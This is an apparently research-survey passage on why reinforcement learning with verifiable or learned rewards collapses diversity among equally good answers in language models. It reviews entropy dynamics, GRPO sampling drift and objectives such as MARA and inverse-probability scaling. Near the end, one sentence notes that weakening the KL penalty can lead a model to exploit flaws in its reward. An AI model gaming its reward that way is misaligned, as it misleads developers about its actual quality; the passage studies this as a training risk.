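Typicality bias cannot explain a loss of variety among correct answers when an automatic check gives all of them the same reward. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward, without a KL penalty, to train 11 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Entropy fell towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

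Cui and colleagues found that performance R and token entropy H closely followed the curve

R = b − a exp(H)

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. But total entropy alone cannot tell us whether the model has dropped wrong answers, as it should, or some of the right ones.

To explain the fall, they assume that every action in every state has its own logit z(a), and that the policy is the softmax of these logits. A small change Δz in the logits then changes the entropy by approximately

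ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

where Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the policy. It is positive when the likelier actions tend to have the larger increases in their logits, and entropy then falls.

The changes in the logits depend on each action's advantage A(a), which is its value minus the policy's average value in that state. With a step size of λ, an ordinary policy gradient update gives Δz(a) = λπ(a)A(a), so

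ΔH ≈ −λ Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes instead of how much the logits change. It gives Δz(a) = λA(a), and the formula becomes

ΔH ≈ −λ Cov(log π(a), A(a))

Suppose a model gives a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. The advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, and a natural gradient update lowers entropy by about 0.2λ. If the model instead gives the correct answer 10% of the time, the update raises entropy by the same amount. In a training run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout, so the answers the model already favoured tended to get high rewards. The covariance was larger on easier problems.

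If every answer has exactly the same reward, every advantage is zero. Both formulas then give no expected change in the logits or the entropy.

Tests of the covariance formula have given conflicting results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The covariance correctly predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 cases, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. In text leading to correct answers, the 1% of tokens with the largest covariances made up only 5% to 18% of the positive total, so the pressure on entropy there came from many tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares consecutive training steps and reports generally weak correlations. It suggests that the theory fails because it assumes plain gradient descent rather than the optimiser used in practice. Both quantities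 also fluctuated from step to step, which may hide a pattern that is clearer between checkpoints.

The assumption of separate logits is also unrealistic for a language model, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the gradient terms are much more complex for transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models.

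Clipping, which PPO and GRPO use, also affects entropy. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), limiting how far probabilities can fall raises entropy, while limiting how far they can rise lowers it. With a 20% limit on increases, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the incentive disappears, while a token at 80% can reach 96%.

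### Why a tie among correct answers is not enough

A model usually gives some wrong answers, so the correct ones have a positive advantage. Under the ordinary policy gradient, an answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The more likely of two correct answers therefore gets the larger increase.

Take a model that gives correct answer A with probability 48%, correct answer B with 32% and a wrong answer with 20%. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.2 each. An update raises A's logit by 0.096λ and B's by only 0.064λ, which widens the odds between them. We can follow this process exactly if the steps are small and the gradient contains no sampling noise:

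| Share of correct answers | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 7.0 to 1 |

The odds grow without limit as the share of correct answers approaches 100%. By then, every policy that avoids the wrong answer earns nearly the maximum reward, so the preference for A comes only from the path that training takes.

Under the natural policy gradient, both correct logits rise by the same amount, so the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) generalises this result by dividing the possible tokens into blocks. Entropy within a block changes in proportion to the covariance between log-probability and advantage inside that block, and this covariance is zero if all the block's advantages are equal. The entropy of the whole distribution can still fall as probability moves from the wrong block to the correct one.

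A KL penalty opposes the drift towards A. But under the ordinary policy gradient, its effect on an answer's logit is also proportional to that answer's probability, so it restores a rare answer only slowly.

### How sampling breaks an exact tie

If two correct answers start with equal probability, the expected update keeps them equal. But training estimates each update from a few sampled answers, whose proportions rarely match those probabilities exactly.

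Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculate what a single sampled token does to the entropy at its position. If the token has index k and advantage A, the change is approximately

ΔH ≈ −λA [S(k) − Σᵢ π(i)S(i)], where S(i) = π(i)[H + log π(i)]

Suppose a policy splits 60/40 between two tokens, and each has an advantage of 1. Sampling the first lowers entropy by 0.078λ, and sampling the second raises it by 0.117λ. Since the first is sampled 60% of the time, the average change is zero. Each update still moves the policy, and many random moves can take it far from its starting point even if they average zero.

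GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all the sampled answers are correct, none has an advantage and the rewards cause no update. If seven out of eight are correct, the seven cannot split evenly between two equally likely kinds of answer, so by chance one kind is reinforced more often. That kind becomes more likely, so the ordinary policy gradient then gives its logit the larger expected increase, which tends to widen the imbalance.

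Li, Galhotra and Cardie tested this in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), using a simulated policy that chose among 300 possible responses. Two groups of 20 responses represented two correct ways of reasoning, which they call modes. Every response in these modes earned a reward of 1, and the other 260 responses earned nothing. Each mode began with a probability of about 48%. Li and colleagues trained the policy with a GRPO-style objective, using 8, 16 or 32 samples per update, and ran each setting 50 times.

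The two modes' shares became unequal, generally more so with smaller groups of samples. The shares stayed equal in a noise-free calculation that represents an infinite number of samples. Because the modes were otherwise identical, sampling must have caused the imbalance.

Li and colleagues then asked whether a mode can recover once it has become rare. They called a mode under-sampled when a group was expected to contain less than one example of it. With eight samples per group, this means the mode's probability is below 12.5%. They varied the size of the second mode (20, 10 or 5 responses), the KL coefficient (0.01 or 0.05) and the number of samples across 900 runs.

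In 832 of the runs, one mode became under-sampled within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those modes returned above the threshold in the next 200 updates, while the typical one fell rapidly towards zero. The KL-regularised optimum keeps both modes above the threshold in every setting, since even the mode with five responses has about 20% of the probability. The modes therefore lost probability because of the training process rather than the objective.

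A mode that has become rare is hard to recover because a response must be sampled before its reward can reinforce it. A mode with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight responses. Even then, its reward has no effect unless the same group also contains a wrong answer.

The simulation greatly simplifies language-model training, since each response has its own logit and learning about one prompt cannot affect another. The recovery rate also combines all the settings, so it doesn't show whether a stronger penalty or more samples made recovery more likely. 200 updates may also be too few for a weak penalty to restore a mode.

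### When rewards barely differ

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, studied prompts for which nearly all of a model's likely answers earn about the same reward. They proved that the expected gradient for such a prompt cannot exceed a constant times

L × G × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer and G measures how sensitive the model's logits are to its parameters. When the reward hardly varies, the prompt has almost no influence on training, whether its average reward is high or low. A similar bound holds for PPO.

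A prompt with many equally good answers therefore produces little pressure either to choose among them or to keep them all. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so updates for other prompts can change the relative probabilities of these answers, and the rewards for this prompt will not correct the change. Razin and colleagues note that Adam, a widely used optimiser, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient for a whole batch of prompts and a prompt with flat rewards still contributes little compared with the others. A KL penalty can still pull the model back, because its gradient does not depend on differences in reward.

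Researchers tested the older language models GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation datasets, looking for prompts where all of a model's answers earned nearly the same reward. Three datasets contained many such prompts with low rewards, and reinforcement learning improved the answers to them very little. Higher learning rates and entropy bonuses did not fix this. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better, and for some datasets 1% of the examples was enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with the full set. This gives developers a good reason to include supervised fine-tuning, even though it often removes much of the variety in a model's answers.

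GRPO weakens the protection that regularisation gives to nearly tied answers. Suppose half of the answers in a group score 0.50 on a learned reward and half score 0.51. After dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as if the scores had been 0 and 1. With the KL coefficient β unchanged, this has the same effect as dividing β by 200. As one answer becomes more common, the standard deviation shrinks further, and so does the effective coefficient. An exact tie still gives neither answer an advantage, but a learned reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score.

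### Telling the explanations apart

A biased reward and imperfect training can both make a model less varied, but they respond differently to changes in the set-up.

| Change | If the reward is biased | If training misses the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Lower β | Log-odds grow in proportion to 1 + κ/β | The pull towards the reference weakens, so imbalances grow more easily |
| More samples per update | No effect on the optimum | Smaller random imbalances, though the likelier answer can still gain |
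| A reward without typicality bias | Tied answers return to the reference odds | Tied answers can still drift apart |
| A different random seed | The same answer gains | Another answer may gain if they started nearly even |

Both explanations predict that variety falls as β falls, so observing this would not show which is right. The size of the effect is more informative. If κ is 0.5 and two answers start with a 60/40 split, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 should raise the ratio between them at the optimum from 11 to 1 to about 87 to 1, whatever the number of samples. Under imperfect training, the ratio has no such fixed relationship to β, because it also depends on the step size and the length of the run.

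Li and colleagues' experiments with real language models give some evidence that correct answers can become less diverse even without a biased reward. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems using GRPO, with an automatic check as the reward, eight samples per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001 towards the starting model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, the diversity of meaning among correct answers to the same problem fell by 42% for the larger model and 33% for the smaller one.

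At the optimum, the correct answers to a training problem would have kept their relative odds, which suggests that the training process caused the fall. The comparison is inexact because it includes only problems that a model answered correctly at least twice in eight attempts, and the set of these problems differs between the original and trained models. The models were also tested on new problems, where the theory does not guarantee that the odds will stay the same.

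Neither explanation fully fits the way models pick random numbers. Typicality bias can only make an existing favourite more common, but most of the models in Ansari's study had a new favourite number after tuning. The favourites may have changed during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was involved. Chance could also produce new favourites, but we would expect those to vary from model to model. The tuned models shared some preferences, which suggests that their training data or rewards had something in common.

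## Objectives changed to spread probability over equally good answers

In theory, a fixed KL penalty preserves the reference model's odds between tied answers, however uneven, but in practice training often fails to preserve even those odds. Researchers have proposed several other objectives meant to give more variety. Each has a known optimum, so its trials also show how closely training follows the theory.

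### Cancelling the reference's preference

Under a KL penalty, two answers are equally likely if the rarer one has just enough extra reward to offset the reference's preference. GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. They set a reward threshold for good answers and choose as an anchor, z, the good answer with the highest reference probability in the current batch. Answers below the threshold keep their reward, while every good answer y gets

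R̄(y) = R(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

Putting this into the Boltzmann formula gives

π_ref(y) exp(R̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β)

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference and β is 0.1, the rarer answer gets an extra reward of 0.27.

To test MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the required format, and anything else earned nothing. They trained the model with several random seeds and with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1. With MARA, many runs stayed close to an even split and still learned the format.

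The ordinary runs lost more variety than the formula predicts. The base model favoured 1, but GX-Chen and colleagues do not give its starting odds, so we cannot calculate the optimum exactly. Every run should still have ended with those starting odds, because β does not affect the odds between tied answers. If the base model wrote 1 a thousand times as often as 2, a collapse to 1 would be optimal, but no run should have settled on 2 or stayed mixed. If it wrote 1 only four times as often, no run should have collapsed. Some runs must therefore have missed the optimum, and sampling drift is a likely reason.

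MARA moves the optimum to an even split, but the pull towards that optimum is no stronger than before because it still depends on β. This may be why only some of the adjusted runs stayed near an even split.

### Stories and molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward, counting the highest-scoring answers in each batch as good. They then sampled ten answers per prompt for a set of creative prompts. RLOO in the table is an algorithm similar to GRPO.

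| Method | Reward from a second model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA raised the reward and the variety of wording, but the variety of meaning was no better than with the other methods and lower than before training. The standard errors for distinct ideas are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a noticeable gain on that measure.

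One reason may be that MARA equalises probability across acceptable texts, so a plot with ten acceptable versions gets ten times the probability of a plot with one.

MARA also ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so an excellent answer becomes no more likely than one that barely passes. And it removes the reference policy's protection against gibberish that a faulty reward model scores highly, making such text as likely as any good answer.

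The third trial used a chemical language model, which writes molecules as strings of characters. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm for designing molecules, and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations. In the main comparisons, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-reward molecules. It did not clearly improve structural diversity, and on one task the number of structurally separate groups fell from 67 to 59. When they doubled the weight on the reward in both methods, MARA found fewer high-reward molecules in three of the four comparisons. On their project page, they say that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, but their results support the quality claim better than the diversity claim.

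### Matching people's preferences

An even split is not always the right aim. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, a designer may want the model to give them in those proportions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching. Their objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y|x)

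This is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference model. The optimal probability of each answer is proportional to exp(r(x, y)), so if the reward has the Bradley–Terry scale, the odds between two answers equal the odds that people prefer one to the other. A KL penalty with β at 1 gives the same result only when the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If people prefer one answer by 1.5 to 1 and the reference model already gives it odds of 4 to 1, the optimal odds are 6 to 1, and the trained model gives that answer 86% of the time.

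Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other regulariser of this kind would work. Suppose we add a function R(π) of the answer's own probability to its reward. At the optimum, R(π) + πR′(π) must equal −r plus a constant. For preference matching, r must also equal log π plus a constant. Combining the two conditions and differentiating gives

πR″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The solutions are −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms have the same average under every policy, so only the first term, the entropy bonus, affects which policy is optimal.

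In practice the plain version produced nonsense. OPT-1.3B, an older open model, ended with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under an ordinary KL penalty. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, so this model was in effect choosing among more than 2,000 tokens at each step. The formula allows this even if people dislike nonsense, because an answer that wins 90% of comparisons against each of 1,000 equally poor alternatives gets only 0.9% of the probability.

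Xiao and colleagues therefore brought back the reference model for unusual text. Their revised objective uses the entropy bonus where the reference probability is above a threshold and the KL penalty where it is below. They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Complete answers are almost never that probable, so the threshold must have applied to individual tokens. In that case, an answer's probability under the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(x, y)) times the product of the reference probabilities of its unlikely tokens. Two answers have the human odds only if this product of reference probabilities is the same for both.

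Xiao and colleagues measured the match by comparing the trained model's odds between pairs of answers with the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B, with β at 1, the average KL divergence fell from 2.23 with the ordinary penalty to 1.57 with a threshold of 0.3. The match was still poor, since a model that always gave an answer preferred by only 21% of people would also score 1.57. Average answer length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 made the match slightly worse and raised perplexity to 10.7.

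Preference matching also reproduces people's mistakes. If 20% of people prefer a wrong answer to the right one, a model that matches their preferences gives the wrong answer 20% of the time when choosing between the two. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

### Entropy bonuses over a large vocabulary

Smaller entropy bonuses, which some developers use with verifiable rewards, can cause the same problem. *TRE* (2026) contrasts the roughly ten actions in an Atari game with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. If a model is certain of its next token, moving 1% of the probability to one alternative adds 0.056 nats of entropy. Spreading that 1% evenly over 150,000 tokens adds 0.175 nats, about three times as much, even though nearly all of those tokens make no sense in context.

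The damage grows with answer length. If 0.1% of the probability goes to nonsensical tokens at each step, 97% of 32-token answers contain none, but only 60% of 512-token answers do. In *TRE*'s experiments, a coefficient of 0.0001 improved results at a length of 32 tokens but no longer helped at 512.

An entropy bonus that is too small has little effect, and the useful range can be narrow. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the loss of entropy, but with 0.002 entropy kept rising late in training. The same study tested an adaptive coefficient, similar to soft actor-critic's temperature. The bonus applied only while entropy was below its starting level, and the coefficient grew throughout that time. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting level.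 Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition ended higher than without the bonus.

Shen restricts the bonus to the most probable tokens, as do Jiang and colleagues, which avoids rewarding nonsense. Shen also rescales these tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, so the bonus depends only on how evenly the model spreads probability among them. *TRE* likewise restricts the bonus to a "trust region" of plausible tokens. However, the bonus doesn't help good tokens that are too unlikely to be included.

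The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, so the value of these bonuses seems to depend on the setting. Even a selective bonus rewards uncertainty about the next token, which may change only the wording of an answer.

### The most entropy for a given quality

Soft actor-critic maximises reward while keeping entropy above a minimum. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, do the reverse. They maximise entropy while requiring the average reward to be at least as high as under ordinary RLHF. If λ is the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint, the optimum is

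π*(y|x) ∝ exp(λ r(x, y))

This is the Boltzmann policy for an entropy bonus with temperature 1/λ, so tied answers are equally likely. A second version also limits the KL divergence from the reference. Its main settings would reduce reference odds of 100 to 1 between tied answers to 27 to 1.

Pan and colleagues trained four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on recorded preferences, using losses similar to DPO's. The version without the KL limit had average diversity 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than RLHF, on a scale where most models scored about 40. Its quality was also slightly higher, although for the two larger models the difference was within the variation between runs. The version with the KL limit had lower quality than RLHF on both Llama models.

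Without a reference, the optimum could also spread probability over nonsense, as in the first preference-matching trial. Pan and colleagues started from fluent models and made one pass through the data at a low learning rate, which probably kept the models far from that optimum.

During training on mathematics problems with live sampling, entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply. A wrong answer earned no reward, but the model could still improve its objective by becoming more random. Applying the entropy term only to correct outputs fixed this. Accuracy on a single attempt was then about the same as with RLHF, but the new methods did better when the models had many attempts, especially on hard problems. The formula no longer describes this modified objective exactly, so the result is evidence for rewarding variety among correct answers rather than for maximising entropy in general.

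### Correcting for how often an answer appears

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, address the drift towards whichever good outcome is already likelier. Their method, inverse-probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability p(i). An outcome's logit then changes in proportion to

p(i) [r(i)/p(i) − Σₖ r(k)] = r(i) − p(i) Σₖ r(k)

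This is zero when each outcome's probability equals its share of the total reward. If two correct outcomes each have a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 75% and 25%, the first outcome's logit falls and the second's rises until both probabilities are 50%.

Sinha and colleagues estimate the probabilities from each group of samples. If seven out of eight correct answers are of one kind, the scaled rewards are 8/7 for each of the seven and 8 for the other, so the update favours the rare answer. They limit the scaling when the estimated probability is very low. The scaling does not help answers that are missing from the group.

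They claim that maximising expected reward inevitably leads to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. This is too strong, because the optimum under a KL penalty keeps every answer the reference can give. But the scaling greatly weakens the reference's influence. If the reference splits 90/10 between two correct answers and β is 0.1, scaled rewards with the KL penalty give a split of about 53/47, compared with 90/10 under the ordinary objective.

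One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. An entropy bonus that counts future entropy would make every path equally likely, and so favour the first goal by 5 to 1. GRPO with an entropy bonus almost always went to the first goal, while the scaled version reached both with similar frequency.

They also tested language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark where several hypotheses fit the same evidence, and measured the share of valid hypotheses each model found.

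| Task | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

These are the largest gains from any of the methods here, but they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, the scaled method found between 18% and 44% of the hypotheses as the researchers varied the group size and the limit on scaling. The result in the table comes from the best of those combinations.

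The method also found more high-reward molecules than REINVENT. On one task, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. GX-Chen and colleagues' REINVENT runs found 5,433 molecules on a task with the same name and threshold, using twice as many reward evaluations. Because the REINVENT baselines differ so much, we can't tell which of the two remedies works better on molecules.

Allocating probability in proportion to reward can leave too much of it on poor answers. If one answer has a reward of 1 and 100 others have 0.1 each, the poor answers together get 91% of the probability. The method also requires a way to tell when two texts give the same outcome, which is easier for a number or a molecule than for a story.

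### Training a model to sample a stated distribution

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) trains models to follow a distribution specified in the prompt, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Answers can be scored as a group, since a single answer cannot show whether the proportions are right. However, if every answer in the group gets the same score, GRPO has no training signal, because it subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score.

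Their solution gives each sampled outcome xᵢ a reward of

2 [q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)]

where q is the requested probability and p̂₋ᵢ is how often the outcome appears among the other samples. If nine out of ten samples are heads and the target is 70%, each head gets −0.38 and the tail gets +0.6. Before GRPO subtracts the mean, the expected update is gradient descent on the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target. That sum is zero only when the two match.

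Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt asked for 0.005. Training lowered this to 0.041, about eight times the target. Arabi and colleagues also tested the model on five families of distributions it had not seen in training. They measured how much further it was from each target than a perfect sampler would be by chance.

| Method | Median excess distance | General knowledge | Instruction following |
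|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| The new reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward removed 36% of the excess distance on these unfamiliar targets. In a separate experiment on opinion surveys and draws from an urn, it removed 80% to 92% of the excess on new prompts of the same kinds, though performance on general knowledge fell by 2.1 percentage points. These results support the idea that tuned models sample badly partly because ordinary training rewards each reply on its own. The method requires a known target and a finite set of outcomes, so it does not yet apply to free-form writing.

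### When an even split is the wrong aim

The objectives also differ in how they treat a near-tie. The table gives the optimal odds between two answers, first when their rewards are equal but the reference policy favours one, then when their rewards differ slightly and the reference policy gives both the same probability.

| Objective | Equal rewards, reference 9 to 1 | Rewards 1 and 0.9, reference even |
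|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 9 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| MARA, threshold 0.8 | Even | Even |
| Preference matching | Even | 1.1 to 1 |
| Entropy under a quality constraint, λ = 250 | Even | 72 billion to 1 |
| Inverse-probability scaling, no KL penalty | Even | 1.1 to 1 |

Maximising entropy under a quality constraint gives exactly tied answers equal probability, but at the λ Pan and colleagues used, it makes the probabilities of nearly tied answers even more unequal than this KL penalty does. Under MARA, the difference between nearly tied answers has no effect if both pass the threshold, which is useful when the difference is noise and harmful when it is real.

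Answers with equal rewards are not always equally useful. A mathematics checker may accept 1/2, 0.5 and 50/100. A policy that split probability evenly among them would write 50/100 a third of the time, whereas one that kept the reference policy's odds would rarely write it. Those odds reflect ordinary usage, which the reward does not measure.

The KL penalty also limits the damage from a faulty reward. *SAGE* (2026) observes that weakening or removing the penalty can help a model solve more problems over many attempts. But doing so often makes training unstable, leads the model to exploit flaws in the reward, or lowers accuracy on a single attempt.

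Variety may have no value to someone who needs one working program. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, scores on a coding benchmark tended to rise as entropy fell during training (correlation −0.80), although this does not show that lower entropy caused the improvement. Spreading probability evenly over equally good answers is more useful to a chemist who can test 100 molecules, because duplicates of the same molecule add nothing.
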